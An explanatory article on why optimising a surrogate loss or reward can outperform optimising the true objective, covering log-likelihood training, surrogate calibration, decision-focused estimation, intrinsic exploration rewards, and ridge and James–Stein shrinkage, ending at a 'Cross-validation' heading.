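# Why training on a different objective can beat training on the true one: regularisation, auxiliary tasks and exploration

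## What are the inner and outer objectives, and how can they differ to good effect?

In machine learning, a program gets better at a task by adjusting itself to data, without a programmer writing out the rules. The *outer objective* is the measure by which people judge the finished system, such as the share of new photographs it labels correctly or the points it scores in a game. The *inner objective* is the loss or reward that the training procedure optimises. The two can be identical, but engineers often train on a different objective, called a *surrogate*, and the finished system often scores better on the outer objective than it would have if they had trained on that objective directly.

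Surrogate objectives are common. Image classifiers are usually trained to assign high probability to the correct label, although their users care only whether the predicted label is right. Many training runs penalise large weights, which users never look at. Some game-playing agents earn extra reward for visiting unfamiliar places, even when doing so adds nothing to the score. Training on a different objective can improve results on the true one because real training differs from ideal optimisation.

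### Gradient descent and overfitting

A model is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters, written together as θ. From an input x, say a photograph, it computes a prediction f(x; θ). A loss function measures how bad the prediction is, and training lowers the average loss on a set of examples with known answers. Neural networks, the layered models behind most current AI, usually learn by gradient descent. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter, and every training step moves the parameters a short way downhill:

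θ(t+1) = θ(t) − α · ∇L(θ(t))

Here L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient and α is the step size. The step depends only on the slope at the current parameters, so a much better set of parameters on the far side of a plateau has no influence on it.

Low loss on the training examples is also not quite what the designer wants. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), in the textbook *Deep Learning*, distinguish two averages of the same per-example loss ℓ:

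True objective: R(θ) = E[ℓ(f(x; θ), y)], averaged over every example (x, y) the world might produce

Empirical objective: R̂(θ) = (1/m) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ), averaged over the m examples at hand

Nobody can compute the true objective, because that would require all the examples. The empirical objective differs from it by chance, so the two generally have their minimums in different places. *Optimization and Deep Learning*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, plots a small example in which the true minimum is near 1.1 and the empirical one is near 1.0.

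The gap can be much wider than that. A model that stores every training photograph with its label and guesses at random on anything else has zero empirical error, but its true error is that of random guessing. Ordinary overfitting is a milder form of the same problem, in which the model fits accidents of the training set that do not recur in new data. Practitioners detect it by holding some examples back from training and testing the model on them.

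### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning nobody supplies the right answers. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that interacts with an environment step by step. The agent's *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each situation. The environment responds with a new observation and a *reward*, which is just a number. A run from a starting state to a final one is an *episode*. The *return* adds up the rewards still to come, with a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

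G(t) = r(t) + γ · r(t+1) + γ² · r(t+2) + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. The outer objective is normally the expected return, which is an average over the randomness in the environment and in the agent's choices.

The simplest case is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. Each machine pays out at its own unknown rate, and the agent has to try several before it can settle on the best.

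### The two levels

Write J(m) for the outer score of a finished model m, where higher is better. A learner A takes a dataset D and an inner objective L, and returns a model A(L, D). The designer has a set of permitted inner objectives and wants the one that maximises

V(L) = E[ J(A(L, D)) ]

The expectation averages over random draws of the dataset and random choices during training, such as the starting parameters. L appears only inside A and isn't used to score the trained model, so it should be judged only by the models it leads to. In reinforcement learning, the agent gathers D by acting, so D also depends on L.

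Grefenstette, Amos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Inner Loop Meta-Learning*, write the same structure as one minimisation nested inside another:

φ* = argmin over φ of L_val( argmin over θ of L_train(θ, φ) )

The inner search finds parameters θ with a low training loss. The outer search finds settings φ that make the resulting model do well on a separate validation loss. These settings can include parts of the training loss itself, such as the weight on a penalty. *Meta-Gradients in Non-Stationary Environments* (Luketina, Flennerhag and colleagues, 2022) applies the same split to reinforcement learning. Its inner loss is a weighted sum of three terms, which improve the policy, improve the agent's forecasts of future reward, and keep the agent's choice of actions somewhat random. The outer search can adjust the weights and the discount factor.

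The nested formula leaves out details of the training procedure that affect which model results. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that large models often have many optima with equal loss. Which one a training run reaches depends on where it starts, how large its steps are and when it stops, so A has to stand for the whole procedure. In early stopping, as Goodfellow and colleagues describe it, a run minimises a surrogate but halts when the outer measure, checked on held-out examples, shows that overfitting has begun. The surrogate may still have a steep slope at that point.

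"Inner" and "outer" have another meaning in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues use "inner alignment" for the match between a goal a trained model has acquired and its training objective, and "outer alignment" for the match between that objective and what the designers wanted.

### Why a perfect learner would need no surrogate

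Suppose A were perfect, so that given J it always returned the available model with the highest true score. Training on a surrogate L could then at best tie with training on J, so any gain from a surrogate must come from some shortfall in the learner. Real learners have only an empirical estimate of the outer objective, they follow local gradients, and in reinforcement learning they collect their own data. A surrogate can help with each of these limits in a separate way.

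With limited data, the memorising model and a sound classifier that happens to get every training photograph right both have zero empirical error, so the error count cannot rank one above the other. A penalty on complicated models can, and a different loss can also separate models with equal error counts. Classifiers usually use the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, which is higher for a model that puts 99% on the right answer than for one that puts 51% on it. Goodfellow and colleagues report that when classifiers train on log-likelihood, their error on new examples often keeps falling long after their training error has reached zero, because training continues to push the classes apart.

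This advantage shrinks as the amount of data grows. On the first pass through the data, every batch is a fresh sample, so gradient descent follows an unbiased estimate of the true objective's slope. The estimate becomes biased on the second pass, when examples repeat. If the dataset is so large that training never finishes one pass, overfitting is no longer a concern, and Goodfellow and colleagues name underfitting and the amount of computation needed as the remaining problems.

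Local gradients cause trouble even with unlimited data. A tiny change in the parameters almost never flips a label, so the error count is flat nearly everywhere and its slope is zero. One remedy is to let the model draw its label at random from its own probabilities and to maximise p, the probability that the draw is correct. Expected accuracy does have a slope, but a faint one wherever the model is still bad. Log-likelihood training maximises log p instead, and by the chain rule

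∇ log p = (1/p) · ∇p

At the start of training on a thousand classes, p is about 0.001, so the logarithm multiplies an example's gradient about a thousandfold. An example with p = 0.9 gets a factor of only 1.1. This difference would not matter to a perfect optimiser with a flexible enough model, since p = 1 on every example maximises both p and its logarithm. With gradient descent, it can determine whether training makes any progress.

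*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Expected-accuracy training sampled labels from the classifier and rewarded the correct ones. It made almost no progress, even with a very large number of samples per photograph. Log-likelihood training raised accuracy steadily, even though only the other method was trained on accuracy directly. This result alone is not conclusive, because log-likelihood training used exact gradients and expected-accuracy training used sampled ones. The paper's new method, MaxRL, provides evidence that sampling alone does not explain the failure. It draws samples in the same way as expected-accuracy training but divides by the number of successes instead of the number of attempts, which moves the weight on each example towards 1/p. With enough samples, it closely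 tracked the exact log-likelihood run.

A shortage of data doesn't explain the effect either. To imitate unlimited data, Tajwar and colleagues trained a small network to solve a million distinct mazes. RLOO, which follows the gradient of expected reward, did worse with 128 attempts at each maze than MaxRL did with four. The team's larger experiments, on Qwen3 language models and mathematics problems, bear less directly on the question because the main comparison is with GRPO, a popular method that already departs from expected reward in weighting each problem by 1/√(p(1−p)).

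The remaining limit applies to agents that learn by acting. Consider two slot machines that pay out with probability 0.4 and 0.6, and an agent that tries each once and then always plays the one with the higher average so far. With probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, the worse machine pays on its first trial and the better one does not. The better machine's average then stays at zero, while the other's can never fall that far, so the agent plays the worse machine forever. More time does not help, because the agent gathers no further data on the better machine. An added reward for trying neglected machines would fix this. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell give a theoretical account of such rewards that treats the agent's knowledge as part of its situation, so an action can be worth taking for the information it provides. They also warn that added rewards can backfire, for example by making an agent fixate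 on a television screen full of noise.

### The best permitted choice is never worse

Suppose the designer's set of permitted inner objectives includes the outer objective itself, in its empirical form where the true one is out of reach. Call that choice L₀. Then

max over L of V(L) ≥ V(L₀)

since the maximum over a set is at least as large as any member of it. Many of the families that practitioners use meet the condition by construction. The lecture notes *Theory of Deep Learning* write a penalised loss as L̂(h) + λR(h), where h is the model, R(h) the penalty and λ its weight, and λ = 0 gives back the plain training loss. MaxRL has a similar dial. It approximates log p by the first T terms of a series, and T = 1 is ordinary expected reward.

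The inequality holds for any learner, but it doesn't guarantee an improvement, because the best λ may be zero. A designer also needs to know when the gain is strict and how to find the L that produces it. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) studies the size of the gain with a simulated bird in a grid of nine squares that form three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of another. The designer's objective is the number of worms eaten. The bird plans a fixed number of steps ahead, and from the worst position it must plan eight steps ahead to reach a worm. A bird with a shorter horizon may find no reward within that horizon, and it then moves at random, much as gradient descent has no slope to follow on a plateau.

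The researchers built the bird's own reward from two parts, one for eating and one for taking actions it had not taken recently from the same square. They searched for the best mixture at each planning depth from zero to nine. The best mixture did at least as well as the designer's reward at every depth, as the inequality requires. It gave no gain at depth zero, where the bird does not plan and acts at random whatever its reward, or at depth eight or more, where the designer's reward already produces optimal behaviour. At the depths in between, the gains were large and sometimes matched or exceeded those from planning two steps further ahead. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, an agent without limits gains nothing from a reward of its own, and the benefit peaks at some intermediate degree of limitation.

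A second version of the experiment removed the limit on planning but let the bird see the worm only when standing on it. The results, in worms per thousand steps, show how badly the true objective can serve a limited learner:

| Agent | Worms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Designer's reward | 0.0086 |
| Random movement | 6.0 |
| Best mixed reward | 74.5 |
| Agent that tracks where the worm could be | 115.3 |

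With the designer's reward, the bird did far worse than one that wandered at random, because it planned as though its observations were complete when they left out the worm's position. The mixed reward, which gave novelty nearly seven times as much weight as eating, recovered most of the loss without correcting that faulty model. The researchers built these worlds to expose particular weaknesses, so the results show that the gain can be very large, but not how often it is.

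Sorg and colleagues acknowledge that a separate reward makes design more complicated. They found theirs by simulating the bird under many candidate rewards, a search that researchers call the optimal reward problem. The inequality applies to the L that is best under the true V, but a designer can only estimate V from a finite number of trials. A search over many candidates may therefore settle on one that scored well by chance in those trials and does worse than L₀ in use.

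## Why can a loss that ignores the final measure make better use of the data?

The wrong loss can beat the right one even when there is only one number to learn. Suppose n measurements scatter around an unknown centre μ and follow the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal bell curve:

p(x) = (1/2b) · exp(−|x − μ| / b)

The number b sets the spread. The task is to estimate μ, and the outer objective is the squared distance between the estimate and μ. An analyst who trains on that measure picks the number with the smallest total squared distance to the measurements, which is their mean. An analyst who minimises the total absolute distance gets their median. Both estimates are right on average, so the expected squared error equals the variance, which is the error that comes from results changing between samples. In large samples the variances are:

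Mean (squared loss): 2b²/n

Median (absolute loss): b²/n

The median therefore needs only half as many measurements as the mean for the same accuracy, even though it minimises a different loss from the one used to score it. A measurement in the tail shifts the mean in proportion to its distance, but it affects the median no more than a closer one on the same side. The sharp peak also helps, because it puts many measurements near μ, which keeps the median close to μ.

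The median's advantage grows with sample size. With three measurements, the variances are nearly equal, at 0.64b² for the median and 0.67b² for the mean. The advantage also depends on the distribution. On normal data, the median has about 1.57 times the variance of the mean, so the squared loss is the better choice.

In both cases the better loss is the one that matches how the data arise. Maximum likelihood is the rule of choosing the parameter that makes the observed data most probable. The logarithm of the Laplace density is a constant minus |x − μ|/b, so maximum likelihood on Laplace data means minimising absolute error. On normal data the same rule gives squared error. The Cramér–Rao bound explains why this rule does so well. It states that an unbiased estimate from n independent observations cannot have a variance below

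1 / (n · I)

where I, the Fisher information, is the variance of the slope of log p with respect to the parameter. For Laplace data that slope is always +1/b or −1/b, so I = 1/b² and the bound is b²/n. The median reaches it in large samples. Statisticians call such an estimate efficient, and the mean on the same data has an efficiency of one half.

### Fitting by likelihood or by cost

The same choice comes up whenever someone fits a model in order to make a decision, such as how much stock to order or how to divide an investment. Write z for the uncertain quantity, w for the decision and c(w, z) for the resulting cost. The outer objective is the expected cost v(w) = E[c(w, z)]. The *regret* of a decision is v(w) − v(w*), its extra expected cost compared with the best decision w*. The model is a family of distributions p_θ, and each θ has a decision w_θ that would be best if p_θ were the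 truth. An analyst can choose θ in two ways:

Estimate-then-optimise: θ maximises (1/n) · Σ log p_θ(zᵢ)

Integrated estimation: θ minimises (1/n) · Σ c(w_θ, zᵢ)

Estimate-then-optimise fits the model without using the cost. Integrated estimation fits it by minimising the empirical objective, which is the average cost on the data. In both cases, the analyst then takes the decision w_θ. Sample average approximation uses no model and picks the decision with the lowest average cost on the data.

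*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) proves that estimate-then-optimise has stochastically smaller regret than integrated estimation when there is enough data and the model is well-specified, meaning that the family contains the true distribution. Under the same conditions, integrated estimation does at least as well as sample average approximation. This order is the opposite of what many researchers expected when they adopted integrated estimation as the obvious choice. "Stochastically smaller" means that, for every threshold, the chance that the regret exceeds it is no higher, so the comparison holds whether a firm cares about average losses or rare large ones.

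With a well-specified model, all three regrets shrink in proportion to 1/n, so the proof compares n times the regret. The expected cost is flat at its minimum, so a small parameter error e raises it by about ½ · eᵀHe, where H is the curvature of the cost. In large samples the errors are close to normal with mean zero, so for a given H the average regret depends only on their covariance. By the Cramér–Rao bound, maximum likelihood has the smallest large-sample covariance in every direction. It therefore gives the smallest regret for any H, and an analyst gains nothing by designing the fitting procedure around the errors that raise the cost most.

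Elmachtoub and colleagues extend the result to decisions under constraints and to decisions that depend on observed features. The gap can be even wider when costs are linear in the decision. *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026) summarises a 2022 result by Hu, Kallus and Mao that the regret of the two-step approach can then shrink at a faster rate, provided the model is right and near-ties between the best decisions are rare. However, these theorems cover a limited class of models. The conditions in the basic version of the 2023 theorem imply that the model has no more parameters than the decision has components, which rules out most neural networks.

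The order reverses under misspecification, when the family does not contain the true distribution. The likelihood fit then converges to the member closest to the truth in average log-probability, which may not give good decisions. Integrated estimation converges to the member whose decision has the lowest expected loss, and sample average approximation converges to w* itself. More data removes the variance of the likelihood fit but not its *bias*, the part of the error that remains after averaging over many datasets.

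### A stock-ordering example

A shop orders stock before it knows the demand. Each unit left over costs 1 and each unit short costs 19. The best order is the 0.95 quantile of demand, the level that demand stays below 95% of the time, because 19/(19 + 1) = 0.95. The shop models demand as normal with an unknown mean θ and a known standard deviation of 1, so the best order under the model is w_θ = θ + 1.645.

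Suppose first that the model is right. The likelihood fit estimates θ by the average of past demand, so its order has a variance of 1/n. The cost fit orders the 0.95 quantile of past demand itself. The large-sample variance of a sample quantile is

q(1 − q) / (n · p(w*)²) = (0.95 × 0.05) / (n × 0.1031²) ≈ 4.5/n

where q is the target quantile and p(w*) is the density of demand there. The cost fit needs about four and a half times as much data for the same accuracy. Its loss depends on each past demand mainly through which side of the order it falls on, and out of 100 past demands only about five lie above. More extreme targets waste more. The variance is 1.57/n for the 0.5 quantile and about 14/n for the 0.99 quantile. In money the difference is modest: with 100 observations the expected regret is about 0.5% of the lowest possible cost for the likelihood fit and 2.2% for the cost fit.

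Now suppose that demand is really exponential with mean 1, a distribution with a long right tail. Its standard deviation is also 1, so the model has the right spread and only the shape is wrong. The true 0.95 quantile is ln 20 = 2.996. The likelihood fit settles at 1 + 1.645 = 2.645, which is 0.35 too low however much data the shop collects, and the shop runs out of stock 7.1% of the time instead of 5%. The cost fit has no such bias in large samples, but few demands fall near the quantile, where the density is only 0.05. Its variance is therefore 0.0475/(n × 0.05²) = 19/n. The two expected squared errors are equal when

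0.351² + 1/n = 19/n, which gives n = 18/0.123 ≈ 146

With fewer observations than that, the biased fit is still the better one. The same formulas give the following expected squared errors in the order quantity:

| True demand | Observations | Likelihood fit | Cost fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50 | 0.020 | 0.089 |
| Normal | 500 | 0.002 | 0.009 |
| Exponential | 50 | 0.143 | 0.380 |
| Exponential | 500 | 0.125 | 0.038 |

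All of these are large-sample approximations. The crossing point also depends on the measure. It is about 127 observations when the measure is expected cost instead of squared error, because ordering too little costs more than ordering too much.

The shop could also correct its model instead of changing the loss. If it switches to an exponential model, which is correct here, and still fits by likelihood, its order is the average demand times 2.996, with a variance of 9.0/n. That is less than half the variance of the cost fit, again without large-sample bias. But with fewer than about 65 observations, the wrong normal model does better than the exponential one, because multiplying the average by about three also multiplies its error by about three. Elmachtoub and colleagues similarly warn that when data are limited, a smaller and slightly wrong model can do better than a correct model that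 needs many parameters. Penalties on the training loss work in much the same way, accepting some bias in exchange for lower variance.

### When the model is only slightly wrong

Hardly any model is exactly right, so in practice it matters how much error the likelihood fit can have and still beat the cost fit. In the stock example, if demand is close to normal but the likelihood fit has a small bias B, the cost fit overtakes it at roughly n = 3.5/B². With a bias of 0.1, this happens at about 350 observations, and halving the bias quadruples that number. The 2023 theorems don't capture this gradual change because they let n grow without limit while the model stays fixed, so any lasting bias, however small, decides which fit is better.

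Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, analyse finite samples instead. They split each regret into parts of different sizes:

Likelihood fit: fixed part + random part of size 1/√n + part of size 1/n

Cost fit: fixed part + 0 + part of size 1/n

The fixed part comes from misspecification and is never larger for the cost fit. The random part arises because a misspecified likelihood fit usually lands on a slope of the cost curve instead of at its lowest point, so small errors in θ can raise or lower the cost. In the exponential stock example, the slope is −0.42, and the regret varies by about 0.42/√n around the fixed part of 0.07. The 2025 paper calls the cost fit's advantage in these two parts its "universal double benefit". The likelihood fit can do better only on the remaining part, which is of size 1/n. It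 does so when the model is right or slightly wrong, and is then less likely to produce very large regrets, up to an approximation error that vanishes as the sample grows. For intermediate regrets, neither fit is always better.

Elmachtoub and colleagues conclude from this that under misspecification any advantage of the likelihood fit is relatively minor. That is true for large samples and clearly wrong models, but when a nearly correct model is fitted to a few hundred observations, the 1/n part can be most of the regret, as in the near-normal stock example.

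*The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes the transition by letting the model's error shrink as the sample grows. If the error shrinks faster than 1/√n, the usual size of sampling noise, estimate-then-optimise has the lowest regret and sample average approximation the highest. If it shrinks more slowly, the order is reversed. At exactly 1/√n, no method is best in general, because estimate-then-optimise has the lowest variance but the highest bias, sample average approximation has the highest variance but the lowest bias, and integrated estimation lies between them on both.

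The direction of the model's error matters as well as its size. Lan and colleagues show that some errors have almost no effect on the decision. For example, if an error moves the true distribution in a direction in which the family can also move, a change in θ can absorb it.

### What the simulations found

The experiments in the 2023 paper agree with its theorems, even with small samples, where large-sample results might be a poor guide. In the main experiment, Elmachtoub and colleagues simulated a shop with five products, whose true demands were normal with means 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 and a spread of 1. The model was given the ratio of the means, 1:2:3:4:5, and had to estimate only the common factor. With 10 to 50 observations, estimate-then-optimise had the lowest regret and sample average approximation the highest. When the researchers gave the model the wrong spreads, from 5 for the first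 product down to 1 for the last, the order reversed. They found the same pattern with a limit on total stock, with demand that depended on two observed features, and in a portfolio problem with two assets.

They also moved the assumed spreads step by step from right to wrong, and the ranking changed gradually, as one would expect from the later theory. With the worse models, extra data stopped reducing regret for both model-based methods. The researchers chose the true distributions in all of these tests, so the results show how the methods respond to a given error but not how large the errors in real demand models are.

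*Autocorrelated Optimize-via-Estimate* (2026) compares estimate-then-optimise with a new method, A-OVE, designed to give the best decision at a finite sample size. A-OVE had the lowest regret in most settings. Estimate-then-optimise had regret of the same order of magnitude, whether its model was correct or slightly wrong. When the model was correct, the machine-learning methods did substantially worse than both. Among the machine-learning methods, better predictions tended to go with lower regret, but the most accurate predictor did not always give the best decisions.

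### Why classifiers train on a different loss

Classifiers are usually measured by the share of labels they get wrong. A surrogate for this measure is necessary for computation as well as useful for statistics. The error count gives gradient descent no slope to follow, and it is hard to minimise by any method. Even for a classifier that separates two classes with a straight line, finding the line with the fewest training errors is intractable in general.

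Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the model output a score f(x) whose sign is the predicted label. The product m = y · f(x), the *margin*, is positive when the prediction is right. The error count charges 1 for a negative margin and 0 for a positive one. Common surrogates replace that step with a curve that has a usable slope:

Hinge loss: max(0, 1 − m)

Logistic loss: log(1 + exp(−m))

Exponential loss: exp(−m)

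The logistic loss is the two-class form of cross-entropy, which is the negative log-likelihood. Its slope goes from −0.88 at a margin of −2 to −0.12 at +2, so wrong examples count for more in training. The hinge loss has a slope of −1 up to a margin of 1 and 0 beyond that. Both curves are convex, meaning they never bend downwards. If the score is a linear function of the parameters, the total loss is convex too, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum worse than the global one.

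Training on cross-entropy is a form of estimate-then-optimise. The model fits the probability of each label by maximum likelihood, and the user then picks the more probable label. If the model is well-specified, this makes efficient use of the data. The probabilities also remain useful if the user changes their view of how bad each error is. A clinic that considers a missed disease 19 times as bad as a false alarm can treat every patient whose probability of disease is above 5%, without retraining the model. A model trained on hinge loss can't be reused this way, because the score that minimises the expected loss shows only which label is more likely.

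### When minimising the surrogate also minimises the error

Take a single input x for which the label is +1 with probability η. A flexible model can choose the score f at this input freely, and its expected surrogate loss there is

η · φ(f) + (1 − η) · φ(−f)

where φ is the surrogate as a function of the margin. The surrogate is *classification-calibrated* if, for every η other than ½, the score that minimises this expression has the sign of the more likely label. With η = 0.7, the logistic loss is lowest at f = log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 and the hinge loss at f = 1. Both scores are positive, so both give the right prediction.

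Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe proved in 2006 that a convex surrogate is calibrated exactly when it has a well-defined, negative slope at a margin of zero. The logistic, hinge and exponential losses all meet this condition. Moving the corner of the hinge from 1 to 0 gives max(0, −m), which doesn't, because its slope at zero is undefined. If the positive class has probability η = 0.7, the expected loss is 0.3f for a positive score f and 0.7|f| for a negative one, so the best score is zero, which favours neither class.

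The 2006 paper also gives a bound for models that have not reached the minimum. Let the excess error be the model's error rate minus the lowest possible one, and define the excess surrogate loss likewise. Then

ψ(excess error) ≤ excess surrogate loss

where the function ψ depends on the surrogate. *Deep learning* (2021), a survey of statistical theory and not the textbook of that name, lists ψ(t) = t for the hinge loss, t² for the quadratic loss (1 − m)², and 1 − √(1 − t²) for the exponential loss. If the excess surrogate loss is 0.01, the excess error is at most 1 percentage point for the hinge loss, 10 for the quadratic and 14 for the exponential. The logistic loss also gives about 14.

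These figures are worst cases, and they do not make the hinge loss the best choice overall. *Binary Excess Risk for Smooth Convex Surrogates* (2014) counts this conversion as one of three sources of error, along with imperfect optimisation and limited data. A surrogate with a looser bound can still lead to a lower final error if training gets closer to its minimum. The bound also depends on calibration. *Multiclass Classification Calibration Functions* (2016), which treats problems with more than two labels, points out that no such bound can exist if some minimiser of the surrogate does not minimise the error.

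A calibrated surrogate may lose its guarantee when the final measure changes. For example, one measure counts a prediction as wrong if an adversary can flip it by altering the input slightly. Calibration no longer ensures that minimising the surrogate minimises this error, according to *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021). *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) gives a condition that no convex loss can meet but certain non-convex losses do, such as a hinge that levels off at 1 for wrong predictions.

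The guarantee for ordinary errors also assumes that the model can represent any function. A restricted family needs a further condition, for instance that it contains a model with the lowest possible value of both the error and the surrogate. Without such a condition, a calibrated loss can lead to a very poor classifier. Suppose that 80% of examples have x = 1 and label +1, that the other 20% have x = 10 and label −1, and that the score is a single weight times x. Any positive weight classifies 80% of the examples correctly. But the average hinge loss is lowest at a weight of −0.1, because the examples at x = 10 have scores ten times as large and dominate the average. That weight gets 80% of the examples wrong. Adding a constant to the score solves the problem, because the model can then separate the two groups and minimising the hinge loss gives no errors.

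## Why does adding a penalty to the training loss lower error on new data?

With few observations, the shop in the stock example did better with a biased fit that had low variance. A penalty on the training loss also adds bias to reduce variance, and the designer can choose how strong to make it.

### The bias–variance decomposition

Let θ be the true value of some quantity and t a learner's estimate of it, which depends on a random dataset. Write m = E[t] for the average estimate over many datasets. The error splits into two parts:

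t − θ = (t − m) + (m − θ)

Squaring both sides and averaging gives two squares and a cross term, 2(m − θ) · E[t − m]. The cross term vanishes because t − m averages to zero, which leaves

E[(t − θ)²] = E[(t − m)²] + (m − θ)² = variance + bias²

When predicting a noisy label, the same steps give a third term, the variance of the noise, which no learner can remove. An unbiased estimate can still have a large total error. A biased estimate has lower total error than an unbiased one whenever its squared bias is smaller than its reduction in variance.

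### Estimating one number

Suppose that a single measurement x has mean θ and variance σ². Without a penalty, an analyst minimises (x − t)² and reports t = x. With a penalty of strength λ on large values, the analyst minimises

(x − t)² + λt²

and reports t = cx, where c = 1/(1 + λ). This estimate has variance c²σ² and bias (c − 1)θ, so its expected squared error, or risk, is

c²σ² + (1 − c)²θ²

The risk is lowest at c = θ²/(θ² + σ²), which corresponds to λ = σ²/θ². With θ = σ = 1, the best c is 1/2, which halves the risk from 1 to 0.5. With θ = 3 and σ = 1, the best c is 0.9, which lowers the risk by only 10%.

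| c | Penalty λ | Risk if θ = 1 | Risk if θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.82 | 7.30 |

When θ = 3, the penalty that is ideal for θ = 1 makes the risk two and a half times what it would be with no penalty, and any λ above 0.25 increases the risk. In general, when |θ| > σ, the penalty increases the risk if λ is above 2σ²/(θ² − σ²).

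However, a small enough penalty always helps. Shrinking x by 1% lowers the variance by about 2% of σ² but adds only 0.0001θ² of squared bias, because the bias starts from zero and its square grows slowly at first. The gain gets smaller with more data. The mean of 100 measurements has variance σ²/100, so with θ = σ = 1 the best c rises to 0.99 and the reduction in error falls to 1%.

### Ridge regression

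A linear model predicts y as a weighted sum of d features. Let X be the table of features with one row for each of n examples, β the true weights and σ² the noise variance. Ordinary least squares minimises the squared prediction error on the examples. Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squared length of the weights:

β̂ = argmin over β of ‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖² = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

The problem separates into d copies of the one-number case. Rotate the features to the principal directions of the data. Along each direction, let s measure how much the examples vary (it is an eigenvalue of XᵀX) and let b be the true weight. Least squares estimates b with variance σ²/s. Ridge multiplies that estimate by s/(s + λ), so the risk along the direction is

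(σ²s + λ²b²) / (s + λ)²

The penalty shrinks the weights most along poorly measured directions, where s is small. These directions arise when features rise and fall together, because the data then determine the sum of their weights but not the difference.

Hoerl and Kennard proved in 1970 that some positive λ always gives a lower expected squared error in the weights than least squares. *High heritability does not imply accurate prediction* (2020), which applies ridge regression to genetic data, attributes this to a reduction in variance without a large increase in bias. This is possible because, in the formula above, the variance falls in proportion to λ when λ is small, while the squared bias grows only with λ². The result is consistent with the Gauss–Markov theorem, by which least squares has the lowest variance of all linear unbiased estimators. *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement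 Error* (2026) points out that the estimator with the lowest variance among unbiased estimators need not have the lowest squared error.

The 1970 theorem doesn't identify a good λ. Along one direction, every positive λ up to 2σ²/b² lowers the risk, but b is the true weight, which the analyst is trying to find. Take two directions with s = 100 and s = 1, noise variance 1 and true weights of 1 in both. Least squares has a total risk of 1.01, almost all of it from the poorly measured direction, s = 1. Ridge with λ = 1 cuts the total to 0.51. If the true weight in the poorly measured direction is 3 instead, the same penalty raises the total from 1.01 to 2.51. The analyst can't tell the two cases apart from the features X, which are the same in both.

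### The James–Stein estimator

Measuring several quantities at once makes it possible to estimate a safe amount of shrinkage from the measurements themselves. Suppose x₁, …, x_p are independent normal measurements of θ₁, …, θ_p, each with known variance σ². If the analyst multiplies all of them by one number, the best choice is

‖θ‖² / (‖θ‖² + pσ²) = 1 − pσ² / (‖θ‖² + pσ²)

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared true values. The denominator on the right is the expected value of ‖x‖², which the analyst can observe. Charles Stein and Willard James built on this in 1961 with the estimator

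θ̂ = (1 − (p − 2)σ² / ‖x‖²) · x

The p − 2 in place of p allows for the fact that 1/‖x‖² is on average larger than one divided by the average of ‖x‖². The total risk is

pσ² − (p − 2)²σ⁴ · E[1/‖x‖²]

With three or more quantities, the James–Stein estimator's risk is below pσ², the risk of the raw measurements, whatever the true values are. With one or two quantities, no estimator can beat the raw measurements for all true values. For ten quantities with σ = 1, the raw measurements have a total risk of 10. The James–Stein estimator has a risk of 2 if all the true values are zero and about 6.2 if they are all one. As the true values become very large, the reduction in risk approaches zero.

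The quantities can be unrelated, but the guarantee covers only their total error. Suppose nine of the ten true values are zero and one is 4. The total risk then falls from 10 to about 7.2. Each of the nine has a risk of about 0.47 instead of 1, but the risk for the remaining quantity nearly triples, to 2.9, because the estimator pulls its estimate towards the other nine. The estimator is therefore an improvement if the outer objective is the total error, but not if it mainly concerns the unusual case.

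When ‖x‖² is small, the estimator's multiplier turns negative and reverses the sign of every measurement. Replacing negative multipliers with zero fixes this known defect and lowers the risk further. The analyst can also shrink the measurements towards any fixed guess, not only zero, and gains most when the guess is close to the truth.

### The penalty as prior knowledge

In Bayesian statistics, an analyst states beliefs about the weights as a probability distribution, the prior, and then updates it on the data. Suppose the prior for each weight is normal with mean zero and variance τ². The most probable weights after seeing the data minimise

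‖y − Xβ‖² + (σ²/τ²) · ‖β‖²

which is ridge regression with λ = σ²/τ². *Optimal ridge regularization revisited* (2026) gives the same reading for noise of variance 1, where a larger penalty corresponds to a narrower prior. In the one-number example, an analyst who expects values of about 3 in size would set λ = 1/9, the best penalty for θ = 3.

On this reading, a penalty helps because it adds information that the data lack, and an excessive penalty corresponds to a prior that is too narrow. The penalty can help even if the prior is false. The Hoerl–Kennard theorem holds for any fixed β, and the James–Stein estimator in effect estimates τ² from the measurements.

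### Cross-validation

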